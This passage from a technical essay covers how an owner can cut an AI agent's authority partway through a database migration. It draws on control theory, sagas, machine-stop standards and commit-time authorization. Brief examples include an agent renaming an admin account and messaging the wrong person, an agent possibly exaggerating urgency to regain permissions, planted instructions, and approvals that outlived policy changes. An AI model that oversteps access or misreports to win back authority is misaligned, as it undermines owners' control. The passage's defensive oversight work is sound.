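An owner can also prepare more than one fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a version of Simplex that can switch between several trusted controllers. Each can recover from a different range of states, so together they cover more situations than any one could. Similarly, an agent could have a read-only mode for use between batches and a mode for use during a batch that permits only the remaining redirects.

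Simplex is attractive for AI because the learned component doesn't have to be verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes Simplex's purpose as limiting a learned controller's "operational authority" to conditions in which the safety assumptions still hold. However, *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such methods to language-model agents an open question, since these agents fail more through reasoning errors and protocol violations than through hardware faults.

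Deciding which states are recoverable may be even harder, because no equation of motion describes how a company's data changes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests a more practical check. It checks whether a command is safe for the vehicle and whether the vehicle could still finish its mission, given the checkpoints still to reach, the areas to avoid and the remaining budget. A permission system could run similar checks on a software agent's remaining steps.

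### Stopping points and points of no return

Safe sets also exist for plans made of separate steps. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) points out that the largest controlled invariant set corresponds to the winning region of a safety game, the positions from which a player can avoid ever losing. For a small plan, an owner can find this region by working backwards. The owner marks every harmful state, then marks any state in which every permitted action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this second step until no new states are marked. The unmarked states are safe. Withdrawing a permission removes some actions, so more states end up marked.

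A safe stopping point is a state in which the agent could lose all its authority without the work getting worse. In each batch of the migration, every customer's record is served from the old database until the first redirect, and the unused copies can go stale without harm. After the hundredth redirect, every record is served from the new database, and the leftover originals are harmless too. The only bad time to stop is between the first redirect and the last, and the owner withdrew permission after the fortieth.

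A point of no return is a step that the agent can't reverse with the authority it has, so reducing that authority can create one. While the agent has permission to write to the old database, it can restore a deleted original by copying the record back from the new one. Once it loses that permission, it can't undo the deletion. The car's point of no return likewise moves from 40 metres before the obstacle to 66.7 metres before it.

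Other steps can't be undone, whatever permissions the agent keeps. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access can't recall information that has already reached a recipient. They also describe a purchase request that times out, leaving the agent unsure whether the purchase went through. Revoking the agent's permission to buy prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first succeeded. The agent, or someone else, needs permission to ask the seller before anyone can tell whether the work has reached a stopping point.

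If the migration agent is left with only read access and the ability to message staff in the middle of batch six, the only useful thing it can do is ask a person to finish the redirects. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count this as safe termination, which they define as ending a task through a specified abstention or escalation. It works only if the person who receives the message is available and has the necessary permissions. If the agent sends the message at three in the morning before a holiday, the batch may stay split for days.

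### Undo actions need permission too

Database engineers have a long-standing method for jobs that might stop halfway. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addressed database jobs that ran for so long, and held so many resources, that they delayed other jobs. It proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga. Each transaction takes effect separately, so other work can run in between. The database system guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or it runs compensating transactions to amend the part that was done. A compensating transaction undoes an earlier step, for example by refunding a payment when the later shipping step fails.

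Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, applies a similar idea to a hypothetical powerful AI told to paint a car pink. The AI starts by building self-replicating nanomachines to do the painting. A shutdown button would stop the AI, but the nanomachines might carry on, so Yudkowsky suggests adding an abort button. The AI would have to build the nanomachines so that, at any time, an abort instruction makes them all destroy themselves with very little further action by the AI. The half-finished plan and the abort together should then have minimal impact on the world.

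The abort still takes a little authority, because something has to send the instruction. Undoing a database migration takes considerably more.

| Step already done | Undo action | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a record | Delete the copy | Delete from the new database |
| Check the copy | None | None |
| Redirect readers | Copy any newer details back, then point readers to the old database | Write to the old database and the routing list |
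| Delete the original | Copy the record back | Write to the old database |

The owner has just withdrawn every permission in the last column. The agent can't finish batch six or reverse it, so the owner's precaution has also prevented the repair. This is why an owner should withdraw the rights needed for clean-up last.

At first, the agent needs fewer permissions to finish the redirects than to undo them. To finish, it only has to change 60 entries in the routing list, provided the copies still match the originals. To undo them, it has to change 40 entries and may also have to write newer details to the old database. But address changes gradually make the copies stale, so an idle agent needs more authority the longer it waits. After an hour, it may also need permission to write to the new database in order to finish.

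Clean-up rights should also be narrow, because an undo action can do serious damage in the wrong place. Deleting the new copies safely undoes the copying for the last 60 records in batch six, because their originals are intact and in use. In batches one to five the originals are gone, so deleting the new copies would destroy the only copies of 500 customers' records. The owner should therefore avoid leaving the agent general permission to write or delete "for clean-up". A better grant would let the agent point 60 named customers to the new database within the next ten minutes, and do nothing else.

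Resetting the agent to an earlier point in its own memory is no substitute for undoing what it did. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. (Claude annotated the runs under a written protocol, so this count depends on a model's judgement.)

They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. Instead of finding Alex in the directory, it renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", messaged the wrong person and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's memory would leave the account with the wrong name. If the owner revoked the agent's administrator rights, the agent could no longer change the name back.

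Owners shouldn't count on an agent to work out a repair when one is needed. In 31% of the 95 runs, something flagged a problem but no response removed the faulty state. It is safer to write each undo action before the step it reverses.

Even then, sagas don't fit language-model agents perfectly. Zhou and Zhang explain that classical transaction methods expect a retry to repeat the same request under the same identifier. After a timeout, an agent may change the arguments, split the request in two or use a different tool, so the system may not recognise the new attempt as a repeat. If this results in two purchases, an undo action could reverse only one. The services that carry out the changes should keep the list of what needs undoing, since the agent's account may be incomplete.

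### Cutting at once, at a stopping point or by stages

Cutting authority immediately is the obvious choice when the agent is already inside the safe set of its reduced authority. It is simple and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Outside that set, an immediate cut causes damage that a short wait could have avoided, such as a collision at 23 km/h or a split batch.

Alternatively, the owner can let the agent continue to its next stopping point and withdraw the permissions there. If each redirect takes a second, batch six needs one more minute. The owner should set a deadline and decide in advance what counts as a stopping point, because an agent that chooses its own could keep postponing it. Even an honest agent can misjudge its progress. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the agent's error before the failure, and in 88%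 of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate program should therefore check whether the work has reached the stopping point, much as Simplex uses a separate decision module.

Waiting leaves the agent with all its authority in the meantime, including powers it doesn't need. A staged reduction avoids this. In the migration, the owner could immediately withdraw permission to copy further batches and to delete anything, since the agent needs neither to complete the redirects. The ban on deletion should also cover the deletion already queued, so the database must check permission when that job runs. Once all of batch six is served from one database, the owner can withdraw write access to the routing list, and finally any remaining clean-up rights. The agent can keep its read access and its ability to message staff so that it can audit the result and report.

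Staging will usually be the best of the three when the agent is mid-task, because it starts reducing the risk at once and still lets the agent finish in good order. But the owner needs a permission system that can distinguish one customer's routing entry from the whole production environment, and must know which steps depend on which rights. Many owners will have neither the system nor the knowledge. They can still wait for the next stopping point, as long as they set a deadline.

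An immediate cut is justified when the expected harm of leaving the permission in place outweighs the work of cleaning up afterwards. An administrator could probably fix a split batch in an afternoon. But if someone discovers that outsiders can read the new database, every address a redirected customer enters there may be permanently disclosed. The next stopping point is then no longer safe, so the owner should stop the agent at once, before it redirects anyone else, and have someone move the 40 redirected customers back.

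The case for cutting authority immediately is also stronger when the owner distrusts the agent. If an attacker may have taken control of it, one more minute of write access could be enough to do the harm they intend. The owner should assume that the agent will put any remaining permission to its worst use, and ask how bad that would be. The damage is limited if the agent can only point 60 named customers to a particular database, but not if it can write anywhere in production.

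If the agent is under suspicion, a person or another program can do the clean-up. In Simplex, the simple controller recovers the system after the powerful one has lost control of it. The owner of the migration can similarly cut the agent off completely and have an administrator or a short, tested script finish the redirects. Neither has to rely on the agent's account of its progress, because the routing list shows which 40 customers have moved. When a trusted replacement is ready, cutting the agent off immediately does very little harm. The decision is harder when only the agent can finish the job in time, as when a car has no other driver. The owner then has to weigh the worst the agent might do against the damage that will certainly follow if it stops.

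### Existing rules for machines, cars and AI systems

Engineers and regulators have already dealt with parts of this problem. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the machine's moving parts. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has brought itself to rest, then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

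An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on an assessment of the risks. The standard therefore lets a machine keep its power briefly if it needs that power to stop safely. A heavy spinning tool, for example, may stop much sooner if its motor brakes it than if it coasts. Withdrawing an agent's clean-up rights last follows the same principle as category 1. But all three categories end with the machine at rest, so none of them fully describes an agent that keeps working with less authority.

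UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, deals with a transfer of authority while the car is moving. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the system starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre to stop the car, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. At 20 m/s, the car travels 200 metres in that time, so the rule depends on the system still being able to drive safely for that long. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the manoeuvre may begin immediately. Otherwise, the system gives up control only when the driver has taken over or the car has stopped.

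Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is much less specific. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in its operation or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it halt in a "safe state". Withdrawing some permissions while the system keeps running is more naturally an intervention, and the article doesn't specify what condition an intervention should leave the work in. An owner could therefore revoke write access in the middle of batch six without contradicting the wording. But a provider that has designed a system to halt in a safe state must already have worked out which states are safe, and the owner could use the same list to decide when to reduce the system's authority.

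## Carrying the controller's memory across the switch

Even if the owner chooses the moment well, the agent enters its new mode with memory it built up under its old authority. The migration agent still intends to redirect record 541, which it can no longer do, and still treats its checks of batch six as current. Control engineers face a simpler version of this problem whenever one controller takes over from another. They solve it with bumpless transfer, which adjusts the incoming controller's memory.

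### How a switch causes a jump

Suppose an electric heater warms water as it flows through a pipe. A controller sets the heater's power using the same kind of formula as the cruise control described earlier:

u = kₚ·e + z

where u is the power in kilowatts, e is the error (how many degrees too cold the water is), kₚ is a fixed weight called the gain, and z is the memory, which changes at a rate of kᵢ·e. Engineers call this a proportional-integral controller. Åström and Murray quote a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, 97% of which belonged to the same family.

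The water is 1 degree too cold. The old controller has a gain of 2 and a memory of 6, so it commands 2 × 1 + 6 = 8 kW. An engineer replaces it with a gentler controller that has a gain of 0.5 and an empty memory. The new controller commands only 0.5 kW, a 94% drop, although the water is still too cold and nothing about the pipe has changed.

To remove the jump, the engineer chooses the new memory so that both controllers give the same output at the switch:

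2 × 1 + 6 = 0.5 × 1 + z

This gives z = 7.5. Bendtsen, Stoustrup and Trangbæk (2005), in *Bumpless Transfer between Observer-based Gain Scheduled Controllers*, give the general rule. For the heater, the new memory equals the old memory plus the error times the difference between the two gains. (Their controllers store the plain sum of past errors and weight it afterwards, so they also divide the result by the new controller's weight.)

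### Keeping the waiting controller ready

To reset the memory this way, the engineer has to know the old controller's output at the moment of the switch and act on it at once. That is difficult if the switch comes without warning. A common alternative is to let the waiting controller's memory follow events the whole time, so that it is always ready to take over. Åström and Murray do this with a tracking equation:

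dz/dt = kᵢ·e + k_aw·(u − uₐ)

Here uₐ is the power the controller's formula gives, u is the power the heater actually delivers, and k_aw is another fixed weight. The first term accumulates the error as usual. The second moves the memory in whichever direction brings uₐ closer to u.

In automatic mode, the controller runs the heater. While its command is within the heater's limits, u equals uₐ, the second term is zero, and the memory works as before.

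In manual mode, an operator sets the power and the controller's command has no effect. If the operator sets 8 kW while the controller's formula gives 0.5 kW, the second term is large and positive. It raises the memory until the formula gives roughly 8 kW too. The operator can then return to automatic mode at any time and the power will barely change.

The match is slightly imperfect because the first term keeps adding error. The memory settles where the two terms cancel, which leaves a gap of kᵢ·e/k_aw between the command and the delivered power. If kᵢ is 1, k_aw is 10 and the water stays 1 degree too cold, the gap is 0.1 kW, and the memory settles at 7.6 instead of 7.5. A larger k_aw would shrink the gap, but Åström and Murray warn that measurement noise can then reset the memory when it shouldn't. They suggest making k_aw a moderate multiple of kᵢ.

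### When the new limit is below the old output

Now suppose the switch also limits the heater to 5 kW. The old output was 8 kW, so no choice of memory can prevent a drop of 3 kW.

The engineer can still make the drop gradual. The old controller could reduce its output to 5 kW before the switch, or the engineer could lower the limit by 0.5 kW a second over six seconds. Lowering the limit gradually leaves the heater with some of its old authority for those six seconds, so it is an option only if the delay is safe.

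In *Bumpless transfer for discrete-time switched systems*, Malloci, Hetel and colleagues tried a ramp of this kind on a simulated steel mill. The mill rolls a hot strip of steel through a line of stands. Each time the end of the strip leaves a stand, the mill behaves differently and a new controller takes over. At each switch, their method moves the output in a straight line from the old controller's value to the new one's, and limits the sideways movement of the strip. This cut the strip's displacement at the exit from 40 mm to 8 mm. Each ramp has to finish before the next switch, so the method depends on a known minimum time between switches.

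Ramping the output is different from running a mixture of the two controllers. Bendtsen and colleagues point out that a weighted average of two controllers can be unstable even if each is stable alone, so an engineer can't assume that every intermediate stage of a fade from one set of rules to another is safe.

The lower limit also changes the right value for the memory. A memory of 7.5 would make the new controller command 8 kW when only 5 kW is available. The engineer should instead set the memory to 4.5 so that the command matches the new limit (0.5 × 1 + 4.5 = 5).

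Even with the right starting value, the controller's memory can grow too large while the heater is at its limit. If the water stays 1 degree too cold with the heater at its 5 kW maximum, the memory grows by 1 every second. After 20 seconds it has reached 24.5, and the controller is commanding 25 kW. Then the incoming water gets warmer, and the outgoing water is suddenly 1 degree too hot. The controller should cut the power at once, but its command only drops to 24 kW and then falls by 1 kW a second. The heater therefore stays at its limit for another 19 seconds while the water is too hot.

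Windup is the build-up of a controller's memory while a limit stops the controller's commands from taking effect. Åström and Murray simulate it with a car under cruise control that meets a 6-degree hill at 5 seconds. The throttle opens fully, but the car still slows down. It gets back to the set speed at 25 seconds, but by then the memory is so large that the controller keeps commanding more than full throttle. The car overshoots the set speed by a wide margin and settles only at about 40 seconds.

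The tracking equation also prevents windup. When the heater is at its limit, u is smaller than uₐ, so the second term is negative and keeps the memory from growing. With the same weights as before, the controller's command settles at 5.1 kW instead of climbing to 25 kW. When the water becomes too hot, the command drops to 4.1 kW immediately. In Åström and Murray's second simulation, the same correction eliminates the car's overshoot. The car still slows down on the hill because its engine isn't powerful enough, but the controller responds properly as soon as the engine's limit no longer constrains it.

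### Why matching the output may not be enough

Setting the heater's memory to 7.5 removes the jump, but 7.5 may not be the right value for the new controller. If it takes 6 kW to hold the water at the right temperature, the memory eventually has to fall to 6. It only falls while the water is too hot, so the water overheats soon after the switch, even though the switch itself is smooth.

Yamé and Kinnaert (2007) explain in *On Bumps and Reduction of Switching Transients in Multicontroller Systems* that a controller waiting to take over has had no influence on the machine, so its memory does not properly reflect the machine's history. They compare the system with an ideal one in which the new controller had been in charge all along. The disturbance after the switch depends on how far the actual state of the machine and controller is from that ideal at the moment of switching. There is no disturbance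 if the two states are the same, even if the output jumps.

They conclude that engineers should judge a transfer by the disturbance that follows it, and that a sudden change in output can be acceptable. This standard is looser than requiring continuous output because it allows jumps, but stricter because a transfer with continuous output can still fail if a disturbance follows. It suits reductions of authority because the new rules often require an abrupt change.

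Three older methods go further than matching the output, and they differ in what the engineer has to know. Hanus, Kinnaert and Henrotte's conditioning technique (1987) works out which target would have led the controller to command what the machine received, then updates the memory as if that had been the target. Suppose the new heater controller starts with a memory of 7.5 and commands 8 kW, but the limit is 5 kW. With a gain of 0.5, it would have commanded 5 kW if the target had been 6 degrees lower. The technique therefore updates the memory using an error of −5 degrees instead of 1, and the excess quickly disappears. For this controller, the technique is equivalent to the tracking equation with k_aw set to kᵢ/kₚ.

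Conditioning requires the controller's own equations and a report of what the plant (the machine under control) actually received, but it doesn't require a model of the plant. The controller must also respond immediately to a change in target, because otherwise no imaginary target would have produced the observed output.

Turner and Walker's (2000) linear-quadratic transfer method adjusts the waiting controller's input to minimise a weighted sum of the squared difference between the two controllers' outputs and the squared difference between their inputs. The input difference matters because a controller given an artificial input to make its output match may react badly when the real input returns.

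*Bumpless Transfer Under Controller Uncertainty* (Zheng, Başar and Bentsman, 2009) shows that a transfer made while the system is steady leaves it undisturbed only if the two controllers' inputs and outputs both match. In practice, this is often impossible. If one controller doubles its input and another halves it, the same input can't produce the same output from both. Most designs therefore match only the output. Malloci and colleagues add that Turner and Walker's method can't help a controller without memory, and doesn't guarantee stability if switches can happen at any time.

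Zaccarian and Teel's approach depends most on knowledge of the plant. Their L2 formulation measures a bump as the squared difference between the plant's actual and ideal behaviour, summed over time. To estimate the ideal behaviour, they attach a copy of the plant's dynamics to each controller, so that the controller's memory evolves sensibly while the controller is inactive. Yamé and Kinnaert caution that this may fail if the model isn't accurate enough or if different conditions require different models.

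Yamé and Kinnaert's own solution gives all the controllers one shared memory. This memory receives the input the plant actually got, whichever controller sent it. The controllers differ only in how they turn the memory's contents into an output, so none of them has an out-of-date history when it takes over.

Engineers can also be wrong about the controller itself. Zheng and colleagues report industrial controllers whose behaviour differed from their design, for example because of software errors or an undocumented old system. Feedback usually hides such differences during normal operation, so they become a problem only when someone tries to switch controllers. Zheng and colleagues add a second loop that measures the waiting controller's actual output and corrects it until it matches the active controller's.

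### A correction hidden by an autopilot

A system that compensates well for a growing problem can make the problem hard to see. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, was cruising at 41,000 feet when one of its four engines lost power. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder.

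Uneven thrust from the three remaining engines tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left. It could not use the rudder, which was the proper remedy. The wheel was about 7 degrees to the left just before the engine failed completely, and about 20 degrees half a minute later. The aircraft stayed almost level throughout, so the attitude indicator gave little cause for concern.

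About a minute after the engine failed, the wheel reached 22.9 degrees, the most the autopilot could apply. The aircraft was still losing speed, and it began to roll slowly to the right. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed and didn't notice. After 67 seconds, he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. By then the aircraft had rolled 64 degrees, and over the next few seconds the wheel returned to the centre. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet before the captain regained control. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

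The plane was already rolling severely before the autopilot was disconnected. Disconnecting it removed a large correction when the plane badly needed it, and the captain did not know the autopilot had been making that correction. The wheel's position would have shown him, but pilots did not routinely check it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

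The captain had been advised in training to disconnect the autopilot as soon as an engine lost power. He could instead have trimmed the rudder left until the wheel was level, then disconnected the autopilot. This would have been a bumpless transfer, because the rudder would have taken over the correction before the autopilot stopped making it.

### What an agent carries into its new mode

None of these works on control covers language-model agents, so the rest of this comparison is an extrapolation. For an agent, controller state would be anything left over from the old mode that affects what happens next. Some of it is in the model's context, the text the model reads before each step, including its instructions, its plan and earlier tool results. The rest is outside the model, in job queues, retry timers and saved credentials, and clearing the context doesn't affect it.

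The old plan is the most valuable part of the memory and also the most likely to mislead. It contains what the agent has learned about the task, such as which batches are finished and which records caused trouble. If the owner wipes all of it, the agent may start again from batch one, much as the heater lost its power when the new controller started with an empty memory. But the plan also contains steps that the agent is no longer allowed to take.

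Queued calls are steps the agent has already handed to another system, such as the deletion of 40 original records. The agent might not think about the deletion again, because it treats that step as done.

Retries are the closest counterpart to windup. If the agent keeps trying to redirect record 541, the refused attempts do no immediate harm. But if the owner restores write access the next morning, the next attempt will succeed. By then the customer may have changed address, and the redirect would send applications to an out-of-date copy.

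A rate limit can produce a larger build-up. An agent that keeps planning 500 changes an hour after its limit falls to 50 will have 1,800 waiting after four hours. If the owner then decides the changes were a mistake, and tells the agent but doesn't clear the queue, the system will keep making them for another 36 hours, much as the heater stays on for 19 seconds after the water becomes too hot. The remedy is similar too. The agent should learn how many changes the system has actually made, and stop planning new ones when the queue reaches a set length.

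Åström and Murray describe a related mistake in more complex controllers, which keep a running estimate of the machine's condition. When an actuator is at its limit, the estimate goes wrong unless the controller bases it on the input the machine received rather than the input it commanded. An agent's log should likewise record a refused redirect as refused. A log that lists every call the agent sent, without the results, will misrepresent the state of the database.

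Cached approvals, such as the saved credentials that Ding and colleagues warned about, are dangerous because they were correct when the agent saved them.

The accident over the Pacific suggests one more item: any correction the agent has been making quietly. Suppose the migration agent had been recopying a record whenever a customer changed their details between the check and the redirect, though nobody had asked it to or noticed. Once it loses write access, the 60 remaining copies in batch six will start to go stale, and the owner won't know why unless the agent explains what it had been doing.

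### A handover record for the migration

An owner can deal with all of these items in a written handover record that the agent receives at the switch. The record lists what is done, what is pending and what is still permitted. The version below is an untested proposal that sorts the migration agent's memory into facts to keep, intentions and approvals to discard, and claims to recheck before anyone relies on them.

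| What the agent remembers | Treatment | What the record says instead |
|---|---|---|
| Batches 1–5 are finished | Keep | 500 records are in the new database, and their originals are gone |
| It was auditing those batches | Keep | How far the audit has got, and that it may continue |
| It has been recopying changed records | Keep as a fact | This has stopped, so copies in batch 6 may go stale |
| The copies in batch 6 match | Recheck | When the agent last compared them, and which copy of each record is in use |
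| It has redirected 40 customers in batch 6 | Recheck | The customers' names, taken from the routing list |
| It has ordered the deletion of 40 originals | Recheck | The job's number, whether it has run, and who can cancel it |
| Its next step is to redirect record 541 | Discard | 60 customers are still waiting for someone with permission to redirect them |
| It should retry refused writes | Discard | Which writes failed, and that all retries have ended |
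| It will migrate batches 7–10 | Discard | 400 records remain in the old database, untouched |
| It may write to and delete from production | Discard | Who withdrew this permission and when, and what the agent may still do |

Each intention marked "discard" stays in the record as unfinished work, ideally with the name of the person now responsible for it. The agent should give up its intention to redirect record 541, for example, but someone still needs to know that 60 customers are waiting. If the agent forgot the step, it might report batch six as finished.

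The agent needs read access to recheck the other items. It should check the routing list even though it remembers redirecting exactly 40 customers in batch six, because the request for record 541 may have gone through just before the switch and the confirmation been lost. When two copies of a record differ, the agent must report both the mismatch and which version is in use, because a person who fixes the mismatch in the wrong direction would erase the customer's updates.

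The text that the agent receives could be short:

> At 14:32, the owner withdrew your permission to write to or delete from production. You may still read production, write in your working folder and message staff. Batches 1–5 are complete. The routing list shows 40 customers in batch 6 on the new database and 60 on the old one. The job to delete 40 originals is still queued, and Priya in database operations can cancel it. Do not retry any write. First compare both versions of all 100 records in batch 6 and send Priya the differences. Then finish your audit of batches 1–5.

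The last two instructions matter as much as the facts because they tell the agent what to do next. This reduces the risk that it will give up on work it could still finish, as some agents did in Santos-Grueiro's experiments.

The facts in the record should come from the databases, the routing list and the job queue, which are more reliable than the agent's recollection. The owner should supply the current permissions. The agent can add what only it knows, such as its habit of recopying changed records or why batch four took two attempts. The record should label these additions as the agent's account.

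Building the record continuously is also better than asking the agent for it at the switch. A sudden reduction leaves no time for a careful summary, and an agent that writes one afterwards may already be confused about what it did. If a program updates the record after every change, the record will always be nearly current, much as the tracking equation keeps a waiting controller ready. All modes could use the same record, as with Yamé and Kinnaert's shared memory. An agent that later regains full authority could then start from what happened in the meantime, instead of from the plan it had when it lost it.

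### Where the comparison breaks down

The heater has a single output, so an engineer can calculate the memory value that makes the old and new outputs equal. A plan has no equivalent number, and the agent may be partway through a redirect, an audit and a conversation with a member of staff, only some of which it can continue. Two plans may also begin with the same action and then diverge completely. The record is therefore meant to preserve facts and commitments, not to keep the agent's next action close to its last one.

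A sharp change in conduct is often correct. The migration agent's best action was to redirect another customer before the switch, but afterwards it is to compare records and send a message. Yamé and Kinnaert's standard allows such jumps, but its ideal case is a controller that had been in charge all along, which doesn't carry over to the agent. A migration agent with read-only access all along would never have split batch six, so it can't show how to deal with the split. A fairer comparison would be with a competent newcomer who has the same permissions and an accurate account of the situation.

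There's also no reliable way to set an agent's memory. An engineer can replace a controller's stored 0 with 7.5, and the old value is gone. When an owner tells an agent to discard a plan, the plan usually stays in its context and the instruction is added to it. The model then has to give the newer text priority at every later step. No one can calculate how a given sentence in the record will affect what the agent does, which is a more extreme form of the uncertainty that Zheng and colleagues describe. Their remedy suggests a simple precaution, which is to have the agent propose its next few actions under the new permissions before any take effect, and to check those proposals against the record.

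The owner can get closer to a true reset by starting a new session that contains only the handover record, so that the old plan can't influence the agent directly. But anything missing from the record is lost, including details that nobody thought important, such as the agent's quiet recopying. Keeping the old session and adding the record to it is probably better for a short interruption to a well-understood task. A new session makes more sense after a long task, when the context is full of outdated material and a program has kept a good record throughout.

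A fresh session is also safer if the owner reduced the agent's authority because something seemed wrong. Bumpless transfer assumes the old controller's output was worth continuing. If the agent's judgement was faulty, or an attacker had planted instructions in a document it read, a smooth handover would preserve the problem. In that case, the owner should build the record from the services' logs alone and recheck everything the agent marked as checked, including the batches it called finished.

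Controllers also have no stake in how a transfer turns out, whereas an agent that wants its permissions back might describe the split batch as more urgent than it is. This is one reason to take the facts from other systems. A record can limit the damage from such a motive but can't remove the motive itself. Compensating rewards are meant to do that.

Finally, even a perfect record does nothing to stop the queued deletion, which could still run while the agent compares records exactly as instructed.

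## Making the reduction bind on actions already under way

Even if the agent follows its handover record exactly, the old database could still delete 40 original records. The agent queued that job while it had permission to delete, and the database can run it without further input from the agent. The owner therefore has to enforce the reduction where changes take effect, as well as tell the agent about it.

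### Work that outlives a permission

An owner usually withdraws a permission by changing one record, such as an entry in an access list or a token (a credential that a program presents with each request). Anything that no longer checks that record continues to run. For example, a database may check permission only when it accepts a job, and a helper program may hold a second token that the agent obtained for it. Checking only the call that started the work misses two problems that Zhou and Zhang note. A helper agent can keep working after its parent changes plan, and a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome nobody knows.

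Zhu and Wang describe a case in which a task's work can continue after every sign suggests it has stopped. A controller cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement, revokes the token that started it, and sees the local process exit. But the task had already queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider, and a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. All three signs were accurate, but each concerned only one component. MCP and A2A, two common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to honour, so an acknowledgement is weak evidence that the work has stopped.

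Similar failures have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command in a different directory. In the other five, an approval outlived a change that should have ended it. In one of these, OpenClaw ran a script that had changed since a person approved it, and in another, it ran a queued action after its owner had tightened the policy. The collection doesn't show how common such failures are, and 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw.

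### Five things to check at the commit

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. A service makes a lasting change only if, when it commits the change, at least one complete and current justification covers that exact change. A justification has five parts, shown in the table for the queued deletion.

| Part | What must be true | For the queued deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live permission names this exact change | The owner permits the deletion of these 40 originals |
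| Premises | The facts behind the permission still hold | The new database still has a copy of each record |
| Dependencies | Any earlier steps are complete | The routing list sends all 40 customers to the new database |
| Binding | The request matches what the permission describes | The job deletes those 40 originals and nothing else |
| Eligibility | The route the request took is still open | Nobody has cancelled this run of the migration |

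When the owner withdraws permission to delete, the grant no longer holds, although the other four parts may. A database that checked only whether the records were in the expected state would still delete them.

The service has to check the permission and write in a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise the owner could withdraw the permission between the check and the write. Databases can prevent this by locking the relevant records or by putting both steps in one transaction.

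All five parts must also belong to the same justification. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a manager gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. After the ticket moves to version 8, the manager gives approval 4 for the new version and later revokes it, but never revokes approval 3. A service that checks each part separately finds a live grant, from approval 3, and a premise that matches the current version, from approval 4. Both claims are genuine and current, but no live approval covers a change to version 8, because approval 3 was for version 7 and the manager has revoked approval 4.

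The difference lies in the order of two logical conditions. If J stands for a justification and s for one of its parts, the rule is

∃J ∀s: part s of J is valid now

meaning that some single justification has every part valid. The faulty service checks only

∀s ∃J: part s of J is valid now

meaning that each part is valid in some justification or other. To enforce the stricter rule, each part carries the identifier of the justification it was issued for, and the service rejects any mixture. If approval 4 were still live, its own five parts would be enough, and the stale approval 3 would do no harm. This kind of mixing appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the 17 advisories.

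A premise that is too strict can block valid work. If the queued deletion required the new copies to be unchanged since the agent checked them, a customer who updated an address in the new database would block a harmless deletion. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so the service refused valid work after someone changed a field the agent had never read. Leaving out a premise that matters is worse, because the service will then accept changes it should refuse.

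### What the check stops and what it costs

Santos-Grueiro built a program called COMMITGATE that finds a complete justification and passes it to the service, which confirms it as part of the write. One test used three services with eight cases each, and 12 of the 24 cases were authorised. With no check, all 12 unauthorised changes took effect. When the program checked the affected record one last time before writing, nine still took effect. With the full check at the commit, none did, and all 12 authorised changes went through.

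The zero result is expected, because the service refused changes under the same rule that the test used to label them. The more informative results are that a last-moment recheck missed nine of 12 cases and that the full check blocked no valid work. In a larger test on LangChain, five models attempted 131 writes. The service applied all 62 that had a current approval for that exact change and refused the other 69.

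Compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy, COMMITGATE added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the step that examines the justification, and less than 1 millisecond on average to a complete path of about 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures therefore measure the time added by COMMITGATE's general design, not the time that checking adds compared with no checking.

A reduction is harder to enforce when one service holds the approvals and another holds the data, because neither can lock the other's records. In this case, COMMITGATE has the approval service issue a reservation, which permits one exact change, works once and soon expires. If the owner then revokes the approval, the reservation remains usable until it expires, so the reduction takes effect only after a short delay. A shorter lifetime reduces this delay but causes more valid work to fail. With 16 workers changing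 separate records on one machine, 95.5% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit, and almost all finished within 300 milliseconds. Most owners could accept a delay that short.

Santos-Grueiro also proved, in the proof checker Lean, that every change committed under the full check has a complete, current justification. The proof assumes that no change bypasses the check and that the policy lists every relevant fact. In practice, the policy's details matter a great deal. The designers of BSC-R, a competing system, rebuilt a version of commit-time authorization, tested it on a suite of attacks, and reported that 44.5% of the rebuilt version's commits were invalid. Santos-Grueiro replies that their version used a different policy and service, and that the suite tested additional requirements.

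### A pause that holds only one branch

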